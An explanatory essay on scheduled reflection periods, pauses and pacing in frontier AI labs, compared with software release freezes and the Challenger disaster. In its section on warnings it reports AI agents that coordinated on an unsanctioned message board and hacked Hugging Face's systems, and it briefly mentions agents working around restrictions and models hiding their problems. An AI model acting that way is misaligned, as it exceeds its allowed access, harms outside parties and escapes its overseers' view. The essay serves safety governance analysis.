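# Scheduled reflection periods in frontier AI development

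## What a scheduled reflection period would stop

A scheduled reflection period is a recurring stretch of time, fixed in advance, when a frontier lab does no work to make its models more capable. Frontier labs are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. During the period, staff document what they have built, look back at what went well or badly, and review safety. As of December 2026, no frontier lab has publicly adopted such a period in full. OpenAI and Anthropic did halt or postpone parts of their training during 2026, and Anthropic has promised a short restriction with each new leading model. People call all of these "pauses", but they stop very different things, so an argument for or against one may not apply to another.

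A scheduled reflection period would stop capability work, meaning research, training and engineering intended to make present or future models more capable. Almost every part of a lab does some of this work, as the path of a single model from first experiment to release shows.

### From experiment to release

A cycle starts with experiments in which researchers try changes to the training method, the data or the model's design, usually on small models, where little is lost if an idea fails. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's account of how its own research staff work, describes several jobs involved in producing a better model: designing an improvement, writing tests that measure it, building the software to try it at scale, catching bugs and misbehaviour during training, and merging the ideas that worked into a core training run. A failure at any of these can hold up the rest.

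Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. It uses many chips for a long time, which makes it the easiest stage for outsiders to watch. Caputo (2025) observed that regulators can tell which companies are scaling up pretraining by tracking the chips and energy it uses.

In reinforcement learning (RL) training, the model then attempts tasks, and the training process reinforces whatever led to successful attempts. During these attempts, the model writes and runs code and uses tools, some of which may reach the internet, so it can cause damage long before release. In the summer of 2026, after a security incident involving its own models, OpenAI halted the RL part of its training for two weeks.

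Staff test the model during and after training, both for dangerous abilities and for how it behaves, and the results can change what the lab may do next. A safety framework is a lab's published policy linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold needs safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to deploy it.

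Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the lab, usually comes before release and sometimes before outside testing. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), a questionnaire the non-profit sent to AI companies, one lab said its outside tests for scheming, cyberattack skills and situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances) came before broad internal use. Another said its outside tests came afterwards. The order matters because during internal deployment the lab starts using the new model in research experiments for its successor. This is recursive self-improvement (RSI), the use of AI models to build better AI models, which can then speed up the next round.

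Release is the last stage, so a stop that applies only to release is narrow. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, OpenAI decided in 2026 not to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model. By itself, such a decision leaves a lab free to use the model internally and to train the next one. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with separate safeguards for each, and withholding a release affects only external deployment.

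These stages overlap. One model may be in testing while another is in pretraining, and research experiments run continuously. Development has no natural break between cycles, so a lab that wants a pause has to create one.

### Staff, computers and AI agents

People are the easiest part of a lab to redirect. When Anthropic delayed its next pretraining run, it moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to other projects, including alignment (making AI systems behave as their developers intend). The count comes from *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). A scheduled reflection period would similarly redirect whole teams for a few days. Researchers who design experiments, engineers who keep training runs going and managers who choose between projects would change tasks. Security staff, most safety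 researchers and the people who serve customers would continue much of their normal work.

Computing is harder to stop, since an idle chip costs money and somebody always has a use for it. OpenAI reported that on August 7, 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models to more secure research environments, after early evidence that they might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, computing for RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. Those percentages imply that the other models had been using nearly three times as much computing as Astra beforehand, and that the total fell by only about 2%. One week of data is not much, and OpenAI claims only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, but it is ordinary for researchers to use chips for one project when they can't use them for another.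 Any stop that covers a single model or project will shift computing to other work in this way.

A lab shutdown designed for 2027 would stop rather little if it left out AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. A shutdown designed in 2020 would not have needed to mention them. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours as a day. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was spending more than $600 a day on agents at the prices outside customers pay. Agents write research code, monitor training runs and fix technical faults. One team has stopped holding office hours for researchers with broken experiments.

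### Five settings

Five settings are enough to describe any stop: what starts it, which work stops, how long it lasts, which tasks people do during it, and what ends it.

A scheduled reflection period starts on a date or at a milestone that the lab chose beforehand, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A milestone such as the end of a training run fits the way the work is organized, but unlike a date, it requires the lab to judge when it has been reached.

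A scheduled reflection period would stop all capability work, on every model and at every stage. The research group Epoch AI divides AI research and development into six phases, which OpenAI also uses in its own account: deciding what to work on, designing ideas, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing results, and communicating them. During the period, a lab would stop the first four phases insofar as they serve capability work. It could still analyse and communicate the results of work already done. Customers could keep using existing models, provided that nobody trains on the data this produces.

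The length is a fixed number of days, which everyone knows at the start.

Staff would use the period for documentation, a retrospective and a safety review, so the time would not be lost. Documentation means a written record of what the lab trained, what it changed and what behaved oddly. A retrospective compares what staff expected with what happened. Labs seldom lack material for one. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), described large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. In the safety review, staff assess whether the present safeguards will hold for the next model. OpenAI has already argued for something close to this. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run.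 Ideally, this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI concedes that the rigour of those industries will be difficult to match. Writing such a document takes time from the people who understand the training run best, who are busy with the run in an ordinary week.

The exit condition, the rule for when a stop ends, requires a scheduled reflection period to have reached its last day and its tasks to be complete. Both are required because staff could otherwise wait for the end date without doing the tasks, or rush the tasks to end the stop early. The condition does not require a finding that the next model is safe. If the review finds a serious fault, the lab must decide separately to stay stopped, and that further stop is a triggered pause.

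### How other kinds of stop differ

| Kind of stop | What starts it | Which work stops | Length | Set tasks | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled reflection period | A date or milestone chosen in advance | All capability work | Fixed; recurs | Documentation, retrospective, safety review | The last day, with the tasks complete |
| Triggered pause | An incident or test result | Whatever the problem touches | Unknown at the start | Finding and repairing the fault | Evidence that the repair works |
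| One-off moratorium | A decision, law or treaty | Training above some scale, often some research too | Long or open-ended | Varies | A judgement that development can safely go on |
| Pre-release testing window | A model ready for testing | Release of that model | Varies by model | Tests of that model | Acceptable results |
| Waiting period | The end of a model's training | Use of that model to improve future models | Fixed; recurs with each model | None necessary | The last day |
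| Steady slowdown | A policy decision | Nothing outright; capability work runs slower | Continuous | None necessary | A change of policy |
| Company holiday | The calendar | Most office work | Fixed; may recur | None | The last day |

The length and scope of a triggered pause depend on the problem that caused it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the fullest public case. The company paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer. Smaller runs and evaluations continued because their results were part of the evidence the company wanted before proceeding. Staff reviewed workloads one by one to see which could safely resume, and moved safety and alignment work into the more secure environments first. No one could have set an end date for this in advance.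 The same is true of *Coordinated Pausing*, a scheme in which developers stop certain work when a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. A scheduled pause cannot replace either one, because a developer whose model fails a test on day 30 of a cycle should not wait until day 120 to respond.

A moratorium would last much longer than a scheduled reflection period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, to restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. People would keep access to today's safe applications. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible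 and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that safe development is possible. These reasons apply much more to a halt of years than to a halt of days. A lab that stops for two weeks in every nineteen gives up about a tenth of its working time.

In that respect a scheduled period resembles pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability progress so that safety work can keep up, without necessarily stopping. Amodei (2026) argued for pacing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026. One method is to cap the computing that a lab may use for AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers a cap more promising than Amodei does. A cap and a scheduled period might reduce a lab's research by the same amount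 over a year, but a cap doesn't set aside time for the whole research staff to stop work and examine what it has made.

### Borderline cases

A week of rest, such as the one OpenAI gave its staff in 2025, is not a reflection period because staff have no assigned tasks. It might recur, and all staff might be away, but no one knows more about the models at the end. A stop counts as a reflection period only if the lab names beforehand the documents that staff will produce by the end. A fortnight can include both rest and review, as long as the review happens.

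Anthropic's postponement of its next pretraining run, from November 2026 to January 2027, is too narrow in scope to count as a reflection period. The reassigned staff had real safety work to do, but as Lifland noted, the company delayed the run without stopping research and development. Experiments can continue during such a delay, and the run may then begin with a better recipe than it would have had in November. RL training can also keep improving existing models. Pretraining gets much of the attention in governance because, as Caputo explains, scale was the main driver of capability for several years and is easy to see, but stopping pretraining does not stop other capability work. A halt to one stage should be named after that stage, in this case "pretraining delay", and count as pacing.

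Anthropic's new waiting period comes closer, because it recurs, lasts 14 days, and was announced in advance. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the company's commitment to keep a model that advances the frontier out of any work "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" for 14 days after training it. The commitment restricts only the new model, and only that use of it. Researchers may spend that time on capability work with the previous model or without a model. The law that Amodei proposes for the whole industry has the same structure but a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Any stop that lets capability research continue by other means is a waiting period, however long it lasts.

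If a lab sent its researchers into two weeks of review meetings but left its AI agents running, about three-quarters of the hours of work would continue, based on OpenAI's ratio from August, when people supplied one hour in every 4.1. This figure overstates how much of the research would continue. OpenAI found that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents produced. People still choose which ideas to pursue, so without them the agents would presumably lose direction or stop.

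That is not much comfort when the period lasts only two weeks. A researcher can queue well-defined experiments the evening before it starts and read the results on returning, and these systems are now good at well-defined research tasks. OpenAI reports that it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out such tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fudan University's summary of an Anthropic document, Claude had written over 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's internal repositories as of May 2026.

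Stopping only people's work might also be more dangerous than not stopping at all. When OpenAI's monitoring system raises its highest-priority alert, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. During a reflection period, agents would keep working while some of those people were away from their desks or busy with a retrospective.

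A reflection period has to stop the work itself, whether people or automated systems do it. If researchers may not start experiments, neither may agents or scripts, and jobs already in the queue may not run. Before the first day, the lab would suspend running jobs, clear the queue and withdraw agents' access to training clusters. Under the usual monitoring, agents could still help with permitted tasks, such as searching months of logs for the retrospective.

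### Safety research that raises capability

The definition is least clear about where safety work ends and capability work begins. Pachocki wrote that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been "very intertwined" with general AI progress, and gave two examples. RL from human feedback, which trains a model using people's judgements of its answers, is an alignment method that was also key to training the early AI assistants. Chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written-out reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, became possible only through capability advances in reasoning models.

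Sorting projects by purpose does not work, because a researcher can sincerely give a safety reason for nearly any improvement to a model, and a better-behaved model is often more useful. Sorting by team has the same problem, and managers can also rename teams. Sorting by effect would be right in principle, but nobody knows an experiment's effect before running it.

A reflection period would restrict experiments according to what they leave behind, because a lab can check that. During the stop, staff may measure, probe, attack and contain existing models. They may also train disposable copies to answer a safety question, provided they stay below a compute limit the lab set in advance and delete the copies afterwards. Except for urgent repairs, they may not train or alter any model that will be deployed or trained further. Staff postpone doubtful cases until the stop is over.

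OpenAI is improving the reward models that score a system's attempts during RL training, so that they better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. Under this rule, its researchers could spend the reflection period running a new reward model on saved records of past attempts to see what unsafe behaviour it detects, but they would have to wait until the period ended to train the next Astra with it.

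Capability work will still benefit from what researchers learn during the period. Someone who learns in an alignment experiment why a reward was faulty will remember it when capability work resumes. A ban on all training would reduce this transfer, but it would also keep alignment researchers from much of their own work for a tenth of the year, which conflicts with the purpose of a safety measure. Allowing alignment training under a compute limit seems better, provided the limit is low enough to keep anyone from running a serious training project under a safety label.

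### A specimen schedule

Suppose a lab works normally for 120 days and then stops all capability work for 14. This 134-day cycle would produce about 2.7 stops a year, totaling about 38 days, or 10.4% of the year. These numbers are illustrative and no lab has adopted them, but 14 days is the length of both OpenAI's RL pause and Anthropic's waiting period.

The stop begins on day 121, even if work is unfinished. Engineers save and suspend any training run under way, and the lab does not extend the cycle to let it finish. Some chips will then be idle, which the lab has to accept in advance, because the Astra restrictions were undermined when idle chips were used for other research.

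| Area | Permitted during the 14 days | Forbidden during the 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Setting safety requirements for the next cycle | Choosing or designing capability projects |
| Research experiments | Analysing and writing up finished experiments | Starting or continuing capability experiments |
| Pretraining and RL training | Disposable runs for safety studies, below the computing ceiling | Any run whose model will go on to deployment or further training; making training data for future models |
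| Testing | Evaluating and attacking existing models, with outside assessors if the lab wishes | Tuning a model in response to the results |
| Internal deployment | Agents for documentation, log searches and safety tests, under normal monitoring | Agents for capability research or engineering |
| Release | Serving existing models; urgent safety and security repairs, with a log entry for each | New models and upgrades |

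Releasing a finished model does not make it more capable, so the ban on releases goes slightly beyond the definition. It is there because a launch would occupy engineers and safety staff who are needed for the review.

By day 134 the staff must finish three documents. The first records every significant training run since the last stop, including failed runs. The second is a retrospective on incidents, near misses and unexpected results. The third is a safety review that sets out the safeguards the next cycle's training will need and the evidence that they work. A senior employee from outside the capability teams reads all three and confirms that they are complete, and capability work resumes the next morning. If a document is missing, the stop continues until it is finished. If the review finds a fault that makes some of the work unsafe, that part stays stopped under a triggered pause with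 its own exit condition, while the rest of the lab resumes work.

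## The argument for stopping on a schedule

A lab could write its documents, hold its retrospectives and review its safeguards without stopping anything. The case for stopping on a date therefore has to show more than that reviews are useful. It has five premises:

1. Continuous development crowds out documentation and review.
2. Staff cannot do some of this work well while development continues, because the system keeps changing and the people who understand it are busy.
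3. Incidents and test thresholds lead to a stop too late, or staff explain them away.
4. A date set in advance means that nobody has to argue for stopping each time.
5. The gain exceeds the cost.

A lab that accepts premises 1, 2 and 5 has a reason to set time aside, but it also needs premises 3 and 4 to justify doing so on a schedule. Events in 2025 and 2026 provide real evidence for premises 1 and 3. The others depend much more on judgement, premise 5 most of all.

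### Does development crowd out review?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 and sometimes less than a week with newer models, a change one tester called reckless. Some safety documentation also came late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that April with no equivalent document, saying it was not a frontier model.

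Fewer days of testing doesn't necessarily mean worse testing, since automated tests can do in hours some of what once took people weeks. Late documents are harder to excuse, because the company chooses its own release date. A model card published three weeks after the release is no use to anyone deciding whether the release was wise.

The evidence from 2026 is less direct. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the lines of code the company merged per engineer per day held constant from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025, and climbed faster in 2026 as its models worked for longer on their own. Although lines of code are a poor measure of progress, they give a fair idea of how much there is to check. OpenAI has proposed that labs should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run, which suggests that such documentation is not yet routine across the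 industry.

None of this proves that a lab must stop to catch up. Software engineers generally prefer to review changes in small batches, soon after someone makes them, because that person still remembers the reasoning and any fault has had no time to spread. A lab that saved its questions for the next stop would let a fault from day 5 run until day 121. So a scheduled period makes sense only on top of continuous review. It can add a review of the whole training setup, which is useful because a hundred changes that reviewers found acceptable one at a time can add up to a setup that nobody would have approved all at once.

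Labs could also protect safety work as a whole continuously. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs disclose how they divide their computing, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that labs then shift computing away from capability research. In their illustrative example, capability research falls from 64% of a lab's computing to 19%, while other research, including safety research, rises from 4% to 11%. Most of the rest goes to serving customers.

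In theory, a stop could match that 11%. If the same lab stopped for 14 days in every 134, and gave safety researchers every chip that capability research left free, their share of computing power would average about 10.7% over the year. But they would get 4% for four months and then 68% for two weeks, which hardly anyone could use well, and a sensible limit on training during the stop would prevent them from using all of it. Reallocation is therefore the better remedy if safety research lacks computing power, and a scheduled stop is better only if it lacks the attention of people who normally do other work.

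### Does the review need everyone to stop?

A model that keeps changing is hard to test. *OpenAI Prioritizes Speed Over Safety in AI Race*, a short summary of the Financial Times report, describes tests that often ran on earlier versions of a model instead of the final one. If training continues after a test, the tested version is not the one people will use.

However, Premise 2 is weak as far as it concerns finished models. Engineers can save an exact copy of a model and test it for as long as they like. If the tests take six weeks, the lab can postpone the release by six weeks and carry on with its other research.

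The argument for stopping on a schedule is stronger for the model's environment than for the model itself. During RL training, agents work in an environment of tools, permissions, shared storage, network connections and monitors, which engineers change all the time. A saved copy of the model includes none of these. To find out what the agents could reach last month, a reviewer needs the logs and help from the engineer who set up the storage, who is probably busy with next month's run.

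The lab could instead rotate its staff, taking a tenth of them off capability work at a time. This would take up about the same number of working hours and leave fewer chips idle. But the other nine-tenths would keep changing the system under review, and the reviewers would have to interrupt them with questions. No frontier lab has tested which arrangement produces the better review, although structured debriefs have improved performance in other fields. Anthropic's reassignment of staff during its pretraining delay suggests that capability researchers can do useful safety work.

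### Warnings that come too late

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas had escaped through it. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected the common explanation that managers had broken the rules to stay on schedule.

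According to Vaughan, most of the people involved had followed the rules. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers saw for the first time that hot gas had damaged an O-ring. The design did not allow for any such damage, but after studying it they concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety and approved the next flight. When later flights brought more damage, they judged it against the damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal something their own standards once counted as a fault. This can happen without anyone being reckless if people see the warnings one at a time and each is a little like the last.

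OpenAI had its own early warning in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had missed several chances to spot this, the first in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using a message board. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months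 while they had access to the board, and discovered it only after the hack.

This is good evidence that waiting for an incident before stopping can mean stopping too late. It is weaker evidence of normalization, which would require that staff had examined the message board and decided it was acceptable. The team that saw it may just never have told the right people.

Test thresholds should give earlier warning than incidents do, but a lab can usually rewrite the thresholds that bind it. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that in April 2025 OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The decision may have been sound, but a model that might have crossed a threshold under the old framework could not cross it under the new one.

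Vaughan's history also shows that scheduled reviews can fail. NASA held a formal readiness review before every shuttle flight, and reviewers repeatedly accepted the O-ring damage, with each approval becoming a precedent for the next. A recurring review can normalize a fault as easily as continuous work can, unless the reviewers compare current practice with the original standard. In a reflection period, staff could start with the safety requirements from the first cycle, list every one that the lab has since loosened, and defend each change again.

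Calendar dates also don't track risk. Suppose an unnoticed fault takes six weeks to grow into an incident. With a stop every 134 days, the chance that one begins within those six weeks is only about 31%, and the reviewers would still have to find the fault. Scheduling stops by milestone would work better, because a stop just before each new model's main RL run would come when the danger is about to rise. Either kind of schedule can supplement triggered pauses by giving reviewers a chance to find problems that nobody thought to set a trigger for, such as a message board.

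Triggers also have a political advantage. Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, argued in 2023 that people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree that certain test results would justify a pause. A scheduled stop requires a bigger concession from sceptics, who would have to give up two weeks of work when, in their view, nothing has happened to justify it.

### Who has to make the case

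On the evening before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F, roughly the temperature of the coldest previous launch. A NASA manager asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The engineers were left having to prove that the launch was unsafe, and their data were too limited to prove it.

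Anyone who calls for a triggered pause must interrupt expensive work, on incomplete evidence, in front of colleagues who want to continue. If the alarm turns out to be false, they will find it harder to raise the next one. A scheduled pause happens by default, so anyone who wants to keep a training run going has to explain why.

This account of how people behave in organisations is plausible, but it is a judgement, and people may argue about postponing the pause instead. In each cycle, some team will be four days from finishing an important run and will ask the lab to wait. If the lab agrees once, the date becomes negotiable. Pausing on schedule would cause the team to lose time but no results, because the lab saves unfinished runs. The lab could also require a written reason for any postponement.

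Staff may also rush to start work before the stop, as software teams do before a release freeze. AI researchers would have the same incentive to launch their riskiest experiments in the last week of the cycle, when the people who check them are busiest. After the stop, researchers would all want chips on the same morning to test two weeks of stored-up ideas. Spreading out the restart would help with that, but the rush beforehand is harder to prevent because researchers will always want results to read when they come back.

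I think the danger of ritual is worse than the danger of rushing.

When a pause is scheduled, people can easily stop for the sake of stopping and fill the fortnight with meetings and templates. Even a serious incident does not guarantee a searching review. On the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, the 2026 post *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* credits OpenAI's own report on the hack with some good practical steps but finds little reflection in it on the company's decisions or safety culture, and treats the outside investigation as far more revealing. A lab that can write an unreflective review weeks after its agents attacked another company can also write one on day 134, when nothing has gone wrong.

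The best available reply is to give outside readers access to the logs, and three outsiders accomplished a great deal in the Hugging Face case. But if the quality of a review depends mainly on who carries it out, a lab might gain more by giving outsiders access all year than by pausing its own staff's work for two weeks.

### What the extra time is for

Amodei thinks advocates of a pause in 2023 could not answer the question "*what would you do with the extra time*?", but he now offers an answer. The models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers current models a rich source of insight into what goes wrong and why. He believes that if labs had an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, and spent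 it on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. The delay would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) lists the four areas in which Amodei would spend the time. One is operational excellence, which covers monitoring, isolating agents from other systems, and repairing faulty training environments and data. The others are alignment, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and testing, which has to improve because more capable models are better at hiding their problems.

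In two weeks, a team can check what its agents can reach, close the gaps and run a backlog of tests. Alignment and interpretability research is much less suited to such a short period, because a project may take months and does not obviously go faster when another team stops. Amodei argues for a year or two of slower progress, so his argument supports a scheduled period only for the operational work and some of the testing.

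People disagree about whether the operational part is enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts that good operations and moderate caution will make much more powerful AI acceptably safe. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says that the driver should stop the car, whereas Amodei would only slow down. A scheduled reflection period would stop the car briefly at regular intervals, then return it to 90 km/h. These pauses are worthwhile if developers use them to check their safeguards, but they don't show developers how close they are to catastrophe.

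If these critics are right, a two-week stop is far too little. That alone is no reason for a lab to reject it, unless managers or politicians would treat it as a substitute for something larger. That risk is real, and it grows the more the lab publicizes its stops.

### One long pause or many short ones

Karnofsky's 2023 essay contains an early version of the alternating pattern. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause both general improvements in AI and the building of more hardware for large training runs. The pause would end once it was clear how to go some distance further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before developers went beyond that point. He thought small scale-ups and pauses might reasonably alternate for decades. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through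 her.

Karnofsky's pauses recur much like scheduled reflection periods, but they apply to everyone and end when the evidence is good enough, not on a set day. The idea that understanding has to catch up repeatedly applies to both. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, similarly argues that developers need enough time at each stage to ensure that the AI they build in the next stage is safe.

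The alternative is to save the time for one long pause near the end, when the models are most dangerous and researchers can learn the most from them. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, attributes a plan of this kind to Anthropic, in which the company races to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pauses and uses its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. An hour of study is probably worth more later, as Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies, but a lab can't be sure it will have that hour. A lab that had never stopped would also find it hard to learn how during the most competitive weeks in its history. Regular stops would at least show the staff which jobs are hard to suspend and who has the authority to suspend them.

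### Does stopping pay for itself?

Some people expect a slower pace to help progress. *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) adapts a military saying for its subtitle: "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) argues that pacing would be strategically useful to the leading labs, whether or not they are sincere, because it would give them time to reduce the overhangs that advancing models have created. In general, an overhang is a capacity that has grown faster than people's ability to use it.

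Scheduled stops seem unlikely to save a lab as much time as they take. To make up the time, a lab that stopped for 38 days a year would have to avoid nearly three pauses a year like OpenAI's two-week halt, or somewhat fewer if each pause also put a large run on hold for a long time. The case for stopping therefore has to count harm to those outside the lab, such as companies its agents might attack. No one knows how much harm a review would prevent.

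Opponents of a moratorium argued in 2023 that a pause would backfire. Alignment researchers would be stuck with old models and would drift back to theoretical work. Chips would keep improving, so capabilities would jump when the pause ended. Research would move to less careful countries and companies. Karnofsky also worried that a partial pause might leave enough loopholes for extraordinarily fast progress afterwards.

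These dangers are smaller when the stop is shorter. The opponents assumed that the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow sixteenfold in a decade but only about 1% in 14 days. Alignment researchers would still have access to the latest models, and few people would change employer, let alone country, in two weeks. The backlog of untried ideas is a more serious overhang, but it too would be limited to two weeks' worth.

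Ground lost to rivals can accumulate over repeated stops. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position looks like a blunder, and prefers to adjust the speed. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down, but Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab is in front.

Because a scheduled stop is short, it avoids most of the ways a pause can backfire, but its benefits are also limited. Two weeks is too short to solve alignment, but it is probably long enough to find a serious fault, such as a message board, that ordinary reviews had missed. Whether regular stops are worth a tenth of a lab's working year depends on how many such faults there are. A lab could make a first estimate by holding just one stop and counting how many it finds.

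## Release freezes and stabilisation periods in software

In 2002, Microsoft halted Windows development for about two months so that thousands of engineers could look for security flaws. Most pauses in software development are much narrower. In a release freeze, a team ships no new features and makes only approved fixes while it tests what it already has. *Open Source Software Development Process* (2020), a research review, reports that open-source projects often freeze for about 15 days and accept only fixes for security flaws and serious bugs.

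### The Linux merge window

Linux is the core of an operating system, and about 2,000 people contribute to it in a year. The Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works* describes their release cycle. The cycle begins with a merge window of about two weeks, when new features are accepted at a rate approaching 1,000 changes a day. Only Linus Torvalds can add changes to the main version. He then closes the window and publishes a release candidate, a trial version for testing. For the next six to ten weeks, developers should submit only fixes. A new candidate comes out about once a week until the software seems stable enough to release.

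For Linux 5.4, the merge window opened on September 15, 2019 and closed on September 30. Torvalds published eight release candidates and released the finished version on November 24, so developers spent almost four-fifths of the ten-week cycle on fixes. The schedule has barely changed since, and Nikula (2025) gives the usual cycle length as nine or ten weeks.

The decision to release depends mostly on regressions, which are faults that break something that used to work. Developers try to fix every known regression but usually release with a handful left, because new features pile up while the main version is closed, and a bigger pile brings more regressions in the next cycle.

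The pile grows because developers keep writing features. They store new work in separate copies of the code, which are combined in a shared trial version so that reviewers can find conflicts before the next window opens. Google's Chrome browser has a similar arrangement. Chromium's *Merge Request Process* explains that new code goes into the main version, while release managers guard a separate branch for the coming release under rules that tighten as the date approaches. In both projects, the freeze protects one copy of the code and leaves most developers free to carry on. Anthropic's pretraining delay works in much the same way.

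A fixed date also encourages people to rush. *Stabilizing a Release*, from the open-source project guide *Producing OSS*, describes developers scrambling to finish their changes as soon as they see a release coming. Rahman and Rigby (2015), in *Release Stabilization on Linux and Chrome*, found a rush before stabilisation in both projects, even though their regular, rapid cycles meant that anyone who missed one release could catch the next.

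Rahman and Rigby also found that small teams controlled the stabilisation work and that the original developers did little of the rework. This counts against stopping a whole lab, which is justified partly on the grounds that reviewers need the people who built the system. But Linux developers discuss proposed changes on public mailing lists, so reviewers can often find out why someone made a change without asking that person. Reviewers at a lab that is behind on its documentation have to ask.

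### Google's error budget

Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its services running, use a numerical trigger for release freezes. They set a target for how often a service should work, and the amount of failure the target allows is the service's error budget. A service with a 99.9% target may fail 0.1% of the time, which is about 40 minutes of complete failure in 28 days. Thurgood (2018), in *Example Error Budget Policy*, counts failed requests instead of minutes, so a service with the same target and a million requests in four weeks has a budget of 1,000 errors.

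Under that policy, a team that has overspent its budget for the preceding four weeks halts all changes and releases, except security fixes and highest-priority repairs, until the service is back within its target. Suppose a service fails for 15 minutes on March 1 and for 30 minutes on March 10. The total of 45 minutes is over budget, so the team stops releasing. On March 29 the first failure drops out of the 28-day window and the total falls to 30 minutes. If there have been no other failures, the team may release again after a freeze of 19 days.

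This freeze would end whether or not anybody had fixed the cause of either failure. A separate rule applies when one incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, about eight minutes in this example. The team must then hold a postmortem (a review that Google's engineers try to conduct without assigning blame) and give top priority to at least one repair that addresses the cause.

Nobody has to make the case for stopping in the middle of a crisis, because the team agreed on the trigger beforehand. If people dispute the calculation, the chief technology officer decides. The same benefit is claimed for scheduled stops, but a lab that wants to avoid an argument each time doesn't necessarily need a date, provided it has something suitable to measure.

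Finding something to count is harder for a lab than for a web service. A lab could set a budget for small failures, such as its agents working around a restriction, and halt some of the agents' work when they exceed it. Staff would then have a reason to report fewer failures, so the count would have to come from automatic monitoring. A budget would not make sense for catastrophes, because the lab cannot accept even one.

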